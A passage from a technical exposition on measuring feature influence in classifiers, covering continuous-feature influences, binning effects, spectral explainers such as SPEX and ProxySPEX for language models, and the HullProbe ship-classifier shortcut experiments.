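Grimmett, Janson and Norris (2012), in *Influence in Product Spaces*, point out a flaw in the original definition. If a bank denied everyone except applicants with a score of exactly 0.9, the possible-change influence would still be 1, although the probability of having that score is zero. Their corrected version ignores zero-probability changes, so it gives 0 here. It still counts rare values in full, so with a threshold of 0.999 the influence is 1, even though an investigator who tried random new scores for a denied applicant would need about 3,000 queries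 for a 95% chance of seeing an approval.

The *redraw influence* of a feature is the probability that the label changes when we replace the feature's value with a random new one. For the bank, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the probability that the old and new scores lie on opposite sides of 0.9. Datta and colleagues used this continuous version of χ for linear classifiers. The redraw influence is as easy to estimate as the influence of a binary feature.

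Hatami's *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* compares the possible-change influence with the *variance influence*, which is the average variance of the label with the other features held fixed. As in the previous section, the variance influence is twice the redraw influence, so it is 0.36 for the bank. Hatami uses labels of 1 and 0, which would give 0.09. The total Sobol index is the variance influence divided by the label's variance, and it is 1 here because the score explains all the variation in the label.

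Keller, Mossel and Sen (2012), in *Geometric Influences*, measure the boundary between the two labels instead. Hold the other features fixed, and let A be the set of values that lead to approval. Now widen A by a small distance r on every side. The *geometric influence* is the limit of

[ Pr(x is in the widened set) − Pr(x is in A) ] / r

as r shrinks to zero, averaged over the other features. For the bank, A contains the scores above 0.9. Widening it lowers the threshold to 0.9 − r and adds a probability of r, so the geometric influence is r/r = 1. For any single threshold, it equals the probability density of the feature at that threshold.

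The geometric influence also measures how fast the bank's approval rate rises as scores rise. If everybody's score rose by 0.01, the bank would approve 11% of applicants instead of 10%, an increase equal to the geometric influence of 1 times 0.01. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that, for classifiers in which higher values never turn approval into denial, the approval rate grows in proportion to the sum of the geometric influences as everyone's values rise together, with the sum itself as the rate of growth.

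Moving the threshold changes some of these measures but not others:

| Measure | Bank approves 50% | Bank approves 10% | Bank approves 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible-change influence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redraw influence | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Variance influence | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric influence, all scores equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric influence, normally distributed scores | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.03 |

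The redraw and variance influences fall as approvals become rare. The geometric influence falls only if fewer people have scores near the threshold, as in the tail of a normal distribution (scores in the last row are in standard deviations).

The geometric influence also depends on the units. If scores ran from 0 to 1,000, it would be 0.001 instead of 1, while the other measures would stay the same. We can therefore use it to compare income with age only after choosing a common scale, such as standard deviations.

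It is also harder to estimate, because a small change in score rarely changes the label. We could raise each score by 0.01, find how often the label changes, and divide by 0.01. In 18,400 pairs of queries, we would expect about 184 changes, with a standard error of about 7% of the estimate. The same number of random redraws would produce about 3,300 changes and a standard error of under 2%. A smaller step would produce even fewer changes, while a larger one would include people further from the boundary.

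*On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (Keller, 2011) puts several of these measures into one family. For fixed values of the other features, let t be the share of the feature's values that lead to approval. Each measure is the average of a function of t. For the possible-change influence, the function is 1 if t lies strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. For the redraw influence it is 2t(1 − t), and for the variance influence it is 4t(1 − t).

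One of Keller's examples shows how much possible-change influence and redraw influence can differ. Suppose a bank sets 100 independent minimum requirements, each of which 99% of applicants meet, and approves only people who meet them all. For any given requirement, about 37% of applicants meet the other 99, so that requirement decides their outcome. Every requirement therefore has a possible-change influence of 0.37 but a redraw influence of only 0.007. Possible-change influence is relevant to whether failing a requirement could lead to rejection, but redraw influence is better for explaining why applicants received different decisions, since few of them fail any particular requirement.

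### Low total influence without a short list of features

Friedgut proved that if a classifier on binary features has low total influence, it agrees on nearly all inputs with a junta, a function of only a few features. The junta therefore serves as a short explanation of the classifier. Dinur and Friedgut conjectured that the same holds for continuous features and the possible-change influence. Hatami disproved this with a type of classifier in which one feature selects another.

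For example, suppose a classifier has 129 independent features. It divides the range of the first into 128 equal intervals, and each interval selects a different one of the other features. The label is +1 if the selected feature is above its median. The first feature has a possible-change influence of almost 1, and each of the others has 1/128, so the total is about 2. Yet any function of 64 or fewer features mislabels at least a quarter of inputs.

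If the features were binary, the same classifier would need seven of them to make the selection. Flipping any one of these seven selects a different feature and changes the label half the time, so the total influence would be 7/2 + 1 = 4.5, and it would keep growing with the number of features to choose from. With a continuous selector, the total stays near 2 regardless of that number.

Hatami proves that a low total possible-change influence does still guarantee a different kind of short explanation. Such a classifier is close to a decision tree of limited depth, meaning that the tree checks only a few features for any one input. The selector needs just two checks per input, although the full tree mentions all 129 features. (In August 2026 Hatami withdrew another theorem in the paper, but these results don't rely on it.)

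### What a median split hides

Investigators can return to the binary or many-valued theory by dividing each feature's range into bins. The simplest way is to split at the median, as Koriche and Bounia did for numeric features in their tests on real datasets. Their best three-feature explanation for the diabetes dataset includes the test "plasma glucose over 117". The number 117 is the median in the data, though a doctor might mistake it for a threshold that the network learned. The network received only whether glucose was over 117, so the explanation can't show how a model given the actual level would use it.

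Splitting at the median can also hide most of a feature's effect. Suppose we know only whether an applicant's score is above 0.5. Two applicants below the median always get the same label, because the bank denies both. The bank approves 20% of applicants above the median, so two of them get the same label with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The global relevance of the split score is therefore (1 + 0.68)/2 = 0.84. With no information it would be 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so the split score seems almost irrelevant, even though the exact score determines every decision.

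This calculation draws a random score within each bin. If we instead replace every score with its bin's midpoint, the classifier receives only 0.25 or 0.75 and denies everyone, so the score appears to have no influence.

More bins reduce the loss, because only applicants in the bin that contains the threshold remain uncertain. With B equally full bins, the relevance error is at most 1/(2B). But the explanation and the search for it both become much larger:

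| Bins per feature | Global relevance of the score | Coefficients for a set of five features | Inputs per block in the search, relative to two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 243 | 58 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 3,125 | 9,500 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 16,807 | 276,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |
| 15 | 0.97 | 759,375 | 563 million |

Ten bins happen to work perfectly because one of their edges is at 0.9, while fifteen are slightly worse because they have no edge there. The last column comes from Koriche and Bounia's guarantee for sets of up to five features, where the block size grows with the tenth power of the number of bins. For sets of up to two features, the block size grows with the fourth power. In their experiments on hidden parities of two features, increasing the number of values from two to six required 101 times as many queries.

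The bin number can also be written in binary digits, as Keller does in proofs, which is simpler in some respects. Eight equal bins need three digits. If all scores are equally likely, the digits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the ordinary Fourier expansion applies. A bank with a threshold of 7/8 approves exactly when all three digits are 1, so each digit has an influence of 1/4. However, these influences mean little to an applicant, because flipping the first digit moves the score by 1/2 while flipping the last moves it by 1/8.

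### Choosing the number of bins

Some features need fewer bins than others. A set with one ten-valued feature and four binary ones has 160 coefficients, compared with 100,000 if all five have ten values. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) notes that methods for building interpretable classifiers from binned features typically use the same number of bins for every feature. Using too few bins merges ranges in which the outcome behaves differently, while using too many leaves some bins with too few records for reliable estimates.

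Krishnamoorthy's method chooses the number of bins separately for each feature, by default from 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15. It measures information gain, how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and stops adding bins once the gain levels off. Maximising the gain on the training data would favour too many bins, because splitting a bin can never reduce the gain.

For our bank, the information gain rises from 0.11 bits with two bins to 0.47 bits with ten, then falls to 0.40 bits with fifteen. It can fall because the fifteen bins don't subdivide the ten. A search over these options should therefore select ten bins.

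Krishnamoorthy uses the bins to train a new interpretable model, not to explain an existing one. An investigator could apply the same rule to a classifier's labels instead of the real outcomes. With query access, the investigator could also avoid sparse bins by generating as many inputs in each bin as necessary. But the rule treats each feature separately, so it could produce too few bins for a feature that matters only in combination with others.

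### An experiment with binned ages

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how binning affects SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and kept the model fixed across the tests. In each test, a program replaced the person's age with the midpoint of the bin containing it before passing it to the model. The six versions used 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

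SHAP and LIME explained the same 120 predictions in every version. Both rely on random sampling, so their scores vary even if nothing else changes. Patel measured this noise by running each method repeatedly on the original ages. The typical change in SHAP's score for age was 2.4 to 59 times its noise across all six versions. The typical change in LIME's score for age exceeded its noise in only two versions, both with three bins, and in only one when Patel expressed each score as a share of the total.

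The model's predictions changed much less. Its label changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the version, while SHAP's score for age changed by a large amount for 45% to 94% of people while the label stayed the same. The ranking of features was also stable, and the three most important ones usually stayed the same.

These results don't show that SHAP is unreliable, because it may be correctly describing a different input. With three equal-width bins, the model receives an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. Patel proves that SHAP then gives exactly the explanation it would give for a person of the midpoint age, compared with other people whose ages have also been moved to midpoints. LIME fits a straight line to the model's outputs around the original age, which can smooth out the steps between bins. Its smaller response could also partly reflect its greater noise.

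The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model. It also concerns scores for individual predictions, so it doesn't show how much binning changes influences or Fourier coefficients.

### Where the threshold lies

Even without binning, an influence doesn't show which values lead to approval. Each bank in this table approves a tenth of applicants:

| Scores the bank approves | Possible-change influence | Redraw influence | Geometric influence | Average change in score needed to change the label |
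|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Below 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Ten evenly spaced bands, each 0.01 wide | 1 | 0.18 | 20 | 0.02 |

Grimmett and colleagues prove that the possible-change and redraw influences, like all influences in Keller's family, stay the same under any rearrangement of a feature's values that preserves their probabilities. We could cut the range of scores into a hundred slices and shuffle them without affecting either number. Ignoring order is reasonable for professions, which have no natural order, but it discards information that matters for scores. The geometric influence depends on the order, since it counts the edges of the approved region, weighted by how many people are near them, but it doesn't show whether a bank wants high or low scores.

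As with binary features, an investigator can recover the direction by noting which way the score moved whenever the label changed. For the bank that approves scores above 0.9, every change to approval comes from an increase in the score. For the bank that approves scores between 0.45 and 0.55, half of these changes come from increases and half from decreases.

Finding the threshold takes few queries if the feature pushes the label in only one direction. The investigator submits one applicant's record with the lowest and then the highest possible score, and checks whether the labels differ. If they do, the investigator tries the score halfway between, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten steps locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the score's range and show how far this applicant's score is from a different decision. Repeating the search for many applicants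 shows how the threshold depends on their other features.

The search can fail if raising the feature can change the decision in either direction. The bank that approves scores between 0.45 and 0.55 denies applicants at both extremes, so the search would end after two queries without finding any effect. The investigator has to test scores at intervals narrower than the band of approved scores to be sure of finding it, which takes about 100 queries per applicant for a band 0.01 wide.

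## What happens with hundreds of features, words or pixels?

A loan form may have 20 features, but a film review has hundreds of words and a small photograph has thousands of pixels. With that many features, a short list of the most important ones can fail to explain even a very simple classifier.

Take a majority vote of 101 yes-or-no features. Flipping one feature changes the result only if the other 100 votes split evenly, so

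Inf_i = C(100, 50) / 2^100 ≈ 0.0796,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 votes out of 100. The total influence is 101 times this, or about 8.

All lists of five features are equally good, because the rule treats every feature alike. By the formula from Koriche and Bounia, the global relevance of a list is half of one plus the energy inside it. The vote is monotone, so each degree-1 coefficient equals the influence, and the five single features contribute 5 × 0.0796² ≈ 0.0317. Pairs and sets of four have coefficients of zero. The coefficient of a triple is 1/99 of a single feature's, so the ten triples together add less than 0.00001, and the full set of five adds even less. Therefore

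relevance = 1/2 · (1 + 0.0317) ≈ 0.516.

An empty list already has a relevance of 0.5. A reader who guesses the result from five votes would be right about 57.5% of the time. To reach a relevance of 0.9, the list would have to name 96 of the 101 features.

The rule is still easy to state in words, as "approve if most features are +1", even though a list of a few features fails to explain it. An investigator who measures all 101 influences and finds them equal might well guess the rule and could then test it with queries.

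### What the theorems guarantee

Two well-known theorems give lower bounds on the influence of a classifier's most influential feature. If a classifier with n features gives both labels equally often, its total influence is at least 1, so some feature has an influence of at least 1/n. The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem of 1988 raises this lower bound to c·(log n)/n for some constant c.

The proof uses noise. If a feature has little influence, its derivative D_i f is zero for most inputs. Adding noise removes most of the energy of such a function, so this energy must be at high degrees. If every feature had a tiny influence, the average degree would therefore be high, and so would the total influence, which equals it.

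With explicit constants, the argument shows that a balanced classifier with total influence I has a feature with an influence of at least 9^(1−I)/I². When I is large, this bound is tiny and the average influence, I/n, is a better one. Together, the two bounds guarantee that any balanced classifier has a feature with an influence of at least about 0.02 with 101 features and about 0.000005 with a million. These values are only about two and five times 1/n, respectively. No theorem could guarantee a much larger influence, because the influences in the "tribes" rule are all of the order of (log n)/n.

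Friedgut's theorem guarantees that a classifier with low total influence is close to a junta. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) states that the junta needs at most 2^O(I/ε) features to match the classifier on all but a fraction ε of inputs, where I is the total influence.

The bound is very loose in these examples, though. Suppose the constant hidden in the O is 1. For the original bank, with a total influence of 1.25 and an ε of 0.05, the theorem allows a junta of 2^25 features, or about 34 million, although the bank uses only three. For the majority vote and an ε of 0.1, it allows about 10^24 features, while the true minimum is 91.

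### The limit near 60 features

Koriche and Bounia had the same problem in practice. With about 60 features, their spectral explainer took several hours to run. The classifier's energy was spread over so many features that none passed the pruning step, which drops features with little restricted influence.

At their usual settings (sets of up to five features and an ε of 0.35), a feature needs a restricted influence of at least 0.02 to pass. In the 101-feature vote, each feature has only 0.012, of which about 0.0063 comes from its own coefficient, 0.0032 from triples and 0.0024 from sets of five. No feature would pass in a majority vote of 61 or more features.

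When too few features pass, the program fills the list with those that have the highest estimated influence. The guarantee still holds, but only because no list of five could gain as much as 0.35 over an empty one. Lowering ε to 0.2 would let the features of the 101-feature vote pass, but the search would need about nine times as many queries, and the best list would still have a relevance of 0.516.

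### Finding interactions in a long text

Methods for long inputs look for a small number of large coefficients instead of a small number of features. *SPEX* does this for a single text. Each feature records whether one word is visible or replaced by a placeholder, and the function gives the model's score for the resulting text. For a sentiment classifier, the score is the number the model calculates for "positive" before choosing a label.

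Analysing the score instead of the label can give a much sparser spectrum. For example, the average of 101 votes has 101 non-zero coefficients, while the label, which is the sign of that average, has 2^100. A sparse description of the score can still predict the label.

Among 1,000 words there are about eight trillion sets of five, so SPEX can't check each set. It finds the large coefficients as follows:

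1. Draw b random sets of words, R1 to Rb. Sort all possible sets of words into 2^b bins, according to whether they share an odd or even number of words with each R.
2. Query the model on 2^b versions of the text, one for each way of choosing some of the R's. A word is visible if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen R's. The Fourier transform of these 2^b scores gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin.
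3. Repeat the queries after switching a fixed group of words, so that visible words become hidden and hidden ones visible. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set shares an odd number of words with the group. If one large coefficient dominates a bin, the sign of the bin's sum therefore reveals one fact about its set.
4. Work out the set from the signs for several such groups.
5. Subtract the coefficient from the bins and look again. SPEX uses three independent sortings, so two large coefficients that share a bin in one sorting will probably be in different bins in another.

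For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", the pair "never" and "fails" has a large coefficient. Switching "never" alone reverses the sign of its bin, but switching both words doesn't.

Switching each of the n words separately would identify any set, but SPEX needs only about t·log₂ n groups for sets of up to t words. This is possible because it takes the groups from an error-correcting code, the kind that repairs damaged digital messages. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when smaller coefficients in the same bin add up. Decoding works if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the set is at most t. With t = 5, SPEX can identify a set of three words even if two signs are wrong.

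The total is about 3·2^b·t·log₂ n queries. With b = 8, a text of 1,000 words takes about 43,000, which the model can process in parallel because SPEX chooses them all in advance. (For a text of 11 words the budget is about 16,000, although there are only 2,048 ways to hide its words.)

### How faithful are the recovered spectra?

The researchers tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. The features were whole sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two datasets. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored the reviews. For the questions, the score came from the probability that the language model Llama 3.2 3B would repeat its original answer.

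They measured faithfulness by R² on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. R² is 1 minus the explanation's mean squared error divided by the variance of the score, so an explanation that always gives the average score has an R² of 0 and a perfect one has 1. The additive column in the table shows the better of LIME and Banzhaf values.

| Task | Features per text | Coefficients found | R², SPEX | R², additive | R², SHAP |
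|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |

SPEX beats the additive methods in every row, but by less for longer texts. SHAP scores very low partly because its values must add up to the score of the complete text and aren't meant to predict the scores of random fragments. Fitting all pairs of features, where feasible, did about as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, for instance, the R² was 0.59 for all pairs and 0.57 for SPEX.

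SPEX finds fewer coefficients as the texts get longer, but it used 256 bins per sorting for every length, so it may just be finding less of the spectrum. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model treats long reviews more simply. For the longest reviews, the 82 coefficients leave 29% of the variance unexplained.

The researchers checked one explanation by editing the text. They gave Llama 3.2 3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever, whereas SHAP gave many of them positive values. Deleting the sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, which supports SPEX's explanation.

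### Fewer queries with boosted trees

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times per text takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many queries. They noticed that when a group of words has a large joint coefficient, smaller groups within it, such as the pairs among three words, tend to have large coefficients too.

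They tested this on 20 examples each from a review task and an image-caption task, using SPEX with enough queries to reach an R² above 0.9. They took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time, and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true in more than 80% of cases. SPEX may have missed sets that don't fit the pattern, but because R² is above 0.9, those sets can account for at most a tenth of the variance in these examples.

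Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on inputs with random features masked and fits gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It then uses the method of Gorji and colleagues to calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set for reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned photographs divided into 48 patches. The full set describes the fitted trees, so this result doesn't show that 200 coefficients capture everything the model does.

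Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones fitted to the same queries. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the photographs. The speedup was smaller than the reduction in queries because fitting the trees also takes time.

The trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random parities of five features each, with no smaller terms. Greedy selection failed on hidden parities for the same reason.

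### Can people read the result?

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades several explanation methods on five levels of evidence. It concludes that the interactions SPEX finds between words or phrases "remain difficult to interpret for researchers". It rates SPEX as partly meeting the standards for faithfulness, expert review and transfer to other data, but as not addressing whether different readers would understand SPEX's output in the same way or whether acting on that output leads to confirmed results. Yu is also an author of both SPEX papers, so the assessment is unlikely to be biased against the method.

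They also question the comparison with human judgement. HotpotQA comes with human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX's interactions matched these annotations better than other methods' interactions did. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three annotated sentences. But the annotators didn't say how the relevant sentences interact, so a match can't confirm the interaction itself.

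The terms are hard to read partly because they are parities. A positive coefficient for two words means that the score tends to be higher when both are visible *or both are hidden*, and lower when only one is visible. Most readers would rather know what the words add when they appear together. We can convert the coefficients to this form, but the conversion multiplies the terms for a set of k words by 2^k, so for five words an error in the estimated coefficient becomes 32 times as large.

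### Are trained models really this simple?

SPEX works only if a few small sets of words account for most of the score. Haris and colleagues tested part of this assumption by estimating how much of four language models' energy can be at degree 15 or higher for inputs of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

They bounded the energy at degree T or higher in two ways. First, this energy contributes at least T times its amount to the total influence I, so there can be at most I/T of it. Second, suppose the total energy is 1 and the noise stability at some ρ is 1 − δ. Each term of degree T or higher loses at least a fraction 1 − ρ^T of its energy, so the total energy of these terms is at most δ/(1 − ρ^T). For example, with ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, at most 5.2% of the energy can be at degree 15 or higher.

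| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from total influence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The paper describes these values as percentages, but even if they are fractions, at most 2% of the energy is at high degrees. A majority vote of many features has about 14% of its energy at high degrees, largely because it turns a score into a label.

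This is good evidence that the models' outputs have low degree, but sparse recovery also needs most of the energy to be in a few coefficients. There are over 10^22 sets of up to 14 tokens among 256, and a low-degree function could spread its energy over all of them. SPEX's usual settings also find only sets of up to about five words, so they would miss energy at degrees 6 to 14. The two spectra also differ, because Haris and colleagues define noise as random changes to numerical inputs, whereas SPEX hides whole words. The R² values above are more direct evidence, since they show that a few dozen coefficients explain about half to three quarters of the variance for long texts.

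Haris and colleagues also report that only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and contrast this with a limit of 1,024 that they derive from Friedgut's theorem. However, no function can have more than ten such tokens, because their shares would add up to more than 100%. The lower figure is more informative, because five such tokens would together have at least half of the total influence. The first and last tokens had the most influence, and every token had some.

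### From one text to the whole classifier

As in the Harmonica experiments, these spectra of texts and photographs are local explanations, and the third word of one review does not correspond to any particular word in another. A random masking hides about half the words, so the spectra mainly describe fragments rather than the complete text. For a 300-word review, R² measures how well the explanation predicts the classifier's scores for fragments of about 150 words. It could be high even if the explanation were wrong about the effect of deleting one word from the full review.

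Averaging local spectra makes sense only if the features mean the same thing in every record, as they do in a table of loan applicants. The average is then exactly the spectrum of the average score when we hide the same features in every record.

This can differ greatly from what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier copies income, half the applicants have high incomes, and hiding income gives a score of 0. The coefficient for income is then +1/2 for applicants with high incomes and −1/2 for those with low incomes. The average is zero, although income decides every case. Averaging the squares would give 1/4, which shows that income matters but not in which direction.

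In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead count how often each interaction appears when they run SPEX on a large model's prediction for each record in a dataset. They select the most frequent interactions and test the selection by adding them to a simple additive model and measuring how well it predicts. Across 79 datasets, the additive model predicted better on average with these interactions than with those chosen in two standard ways.

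That supports counting as a way to build a better model. It is weaker evidence about what the large model relies on, because an interaction can help predict the outcome whether or not the large model uses it. The datasets also had fewer than ten features, so there were at most 512 ways to hide them, and the researchers used 500 queries per record. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting works for hundreds of features.

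We can avoid combining local spectra if the function itself measures the model's behaviour over many inputs. Butler and colleagues did this for attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. Each feature was whether one of 96 heads in a Llama model was switched on, and the function was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They measured accuracy for 5,000 random combinations of heads, which took about two and a half hours. When they used the resulting spectrum to decide which heads to keep, the reduced model did better on the remaining 111 questions than one chosen with an additive explanation. However, this method requires access to the inside of the model, and the spectrum describes the model's components rather than the words the model responds to.

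## Do the measures find what a real classifier relies on?

Koriche and Bounia could check their method on hidden parities because they had chosen the hidden features. Investigators don't know which features an ordinary trained network relies on, so they have no correct answer to compare the measured influences with. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) address this by training networks on photographs in which one part of the picture usually indicates the label. The networks learn to rely on that part, and a good measure should detect it.

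The classifiers identify a ship's type from a photograph. Ship types differ mostly in the superstructure, everything above the hull, such as a bulk carrier's cranes or the piping on a tanker's deck. A classifier can score well by relying on the hull, because hulls also vary somewhat between types. But it may then fail if a ship gets a new hull or if something hides the superstructure.

### Sixty-four versions of one ship

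Mohammad and Younis divide each ship into hull and superstructure, and each of these into thirds along its length, which gives six parts. Averaging results over many ships makes sense because each part means roughly the same thing in every photograph, unlike the third word of a review.

Each ship is paired with a donor ship of a different type. Each of the six parts can come from the original or the donor, so there are 2^6 = 64 versions of the picture. A program fits each donor part to the original outline and fills any gaps.

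The classifier chooses between 26 types, but influence is defined for two labels, so each version is labelled +1 if the classifier still predicts the original ship's type and −1 otherwise. The 64 labels form a complete truth table, like the eight rows of the loan table, so the Fourier transform gives every coefficient for that ship and donor exactly. Each part's influence is calculated from the 32 pairs of versions that differ only in that part. The final figures are averages over many ships, with four donors for each ship.

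Editing a picture leaves seams, and these could change the label even if the new part looked just like the old one. Mohammad and Younis therefore repeat the swaps with two donors of the *same* type as the original ship, and subtract:

corrected influence = influence with other-type donors − influence with same-type donors.

When the donor is a ship of the same type, the correct label stays the same, so any change in the classifier's label must come from the editing or from ordinary differences between ships of that type. Subtracting the rate of label changes in same-type swaps works only if the seams left by editing affect the classifier equally in both kinds of swap. The result can also be slightly negative, so a corrected influence is no longer a probability.

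### Planting a shortcut

For the main test, Mohammad and Younis trained networks to sort ships into two classes that differ in their superstructures. They gave each ship one of two fixed hulls, and the hull matched the class in 90% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. A network that relied on the hull would do well in training and badly on test pictures with the wrong hull.

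They trained 45 networks, three for each combination of three hull pairs and five training methods. For each network, they measured how often swapping the whole hull for the other planted one changed the label. They compared this flip rate with worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any group of test pictures. The table gives the averages for each training method.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
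|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Equal numbers from every group (SUBG) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Extra weight on examples an earlier network got wrong (JTT) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Extra weight on the worst group (GroupDRO) | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups (DFR) | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Across the 45 networks, the correlation between the two measures was −0.94. The flip rate was high where the network relied on the hull and low where retraining had mostly removed that reliance.

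However, much of this correlation is built into the test. Swapping the hull turns a picture with the right hull into one with the wrong hull. With only two classes, a flip means that the network classifies exactly one of the two pictures correctly, so the flip rate is roughly the accuracy with the right hull minus the accuracy with the wrong one. In the table, worst-group accuracy and flip rate add up to between 0.74 and 0.78 for every method. The correlation confirms that the swaps work as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the flip rate measures reliance. The flip rate's practical advantage is that nobody has to know the groups in advance.

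A better check used a third hull that was not in the training data. For one pair of planted hulls, swapping one for the other gave a flip rate of 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.08 after DFR. Swapping in the third hull gave 0.23 and 0.12. Ordinary training still gave the higher rate, so the measure detects more than memorization of two particular hulls, but the difference between the methods fell from 0.71 to 0.11.

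Mohammad and Younis also planted shortcuts by recolouring part of the picture. One was a watermark too small for the networks to learn, so a good measure should find almost no reliance on it. Its flip rate was 0.08 after ordinary training, compared with 0.39 for a planted hull colour. This is useful evidence against false alarms, although the test recoloured parts rather than swapping them.

Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE, three standard methods that score regions of a picture by importance, did worse with the planted hull colour. The share of importance they placed on the hull varied by at most 0.05 between training methods, while the flip rate fell from 0.39 to 0.12. Someone using these scores could correctly identify the hull as important but miss that retraining had removed most of the network's reliance on it.

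None of the planted tests checks the complete method. They use two classes instead of 26, swap the whole hull at once, and don't apply the same-type correction. They show that swapping can rank networks by how much each relies on a known shortcut, but not that the method correctly divides the influence between six parts of an ordinary ship.

### What the classifier uses in ordinary photographs

Mohammad and Younis then applied the full method to a network that predicts the correct type for 77.6% of test photographs. The table gives the average influences for 277 ships.

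| Part | Other-type donors | Same-type donors | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The hull accounts for 46% of the total corrected influence, with a 95% interval of 41% to 52%. The correction reduces the average influence from 0.18 to 0.06, so two thirds of what a simple swapping experiment would attribute to the parts comes from seams and from differences between ships of the same type. But the correction shrinks the figures for hull and superstructure about equally, so the hull's share would have been 45% without it.

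The assumption about seams is harder to check. When Mohammad and Younis chose donors with poorly matching shapes, which make worse composites, the hull's share stayed about the same (52% instead of 51% in a sample of 61 ships). This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a hull and superstructure from different types might fit together badly in a way that a same-type swap never reproduces. The correction would then remove only part of the damage.

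The share also depends on where the hull ends. Replacing the program's boundaries with hand-drawn ones changed the share by only one percentage point. Moving every boundary three pixels one way lowered it by five points, and moving them three pixels the other way raised it by ten. Mohammad and Younis therefore trust the direction of a comparison but not a difference of three to five points.

In 476 pictures that combined one type's hull with another type's superstructure, the classifier named the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type 4.8%, and a third type the remaining 22%. So the hull's share of 46% doesn't mean that it decides the type in 46% of cases. A hull from another type often prevents the correct answer without making the classifier choose the hull's own type. The influences can't capture this, because the label −1 covers every wrong type.

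The spectrum describes how the parts combine. Mohammad and Younis calculate it from the share of donors whose type the classifier still predicts correctly. Single parts account for 63% of the variance between the 64 versions, pairs for 17% and larger groups for 20%. A list of six separate effects is therefore a fair summary of this average, but individual decisions may involve more interaction, because interactions in opposite directions for different donors cancel in the average.

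The average effects also don't show how fragile some decisions are. For 44% of ships, swapping a single part with at least one of the four donors changed the answer, while for 8% no combination of parts did. These figures depend on the number of donors, because each extra donor adds another chance to find a swap that changes the answer.

The same approach gave a plausible result for cars, which Mohammad and Younis divided into five parts. The roof and windows had a corrected influence of 0.48 and the wheels −0.02. Single parts accounted for 94% of the variance. The number of combinations becomes impractical above about eight parts. Animals or people would also be difficult because their parts don't line up from one picture to the next.

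### Did debiasing reduce the reliance on hulls?

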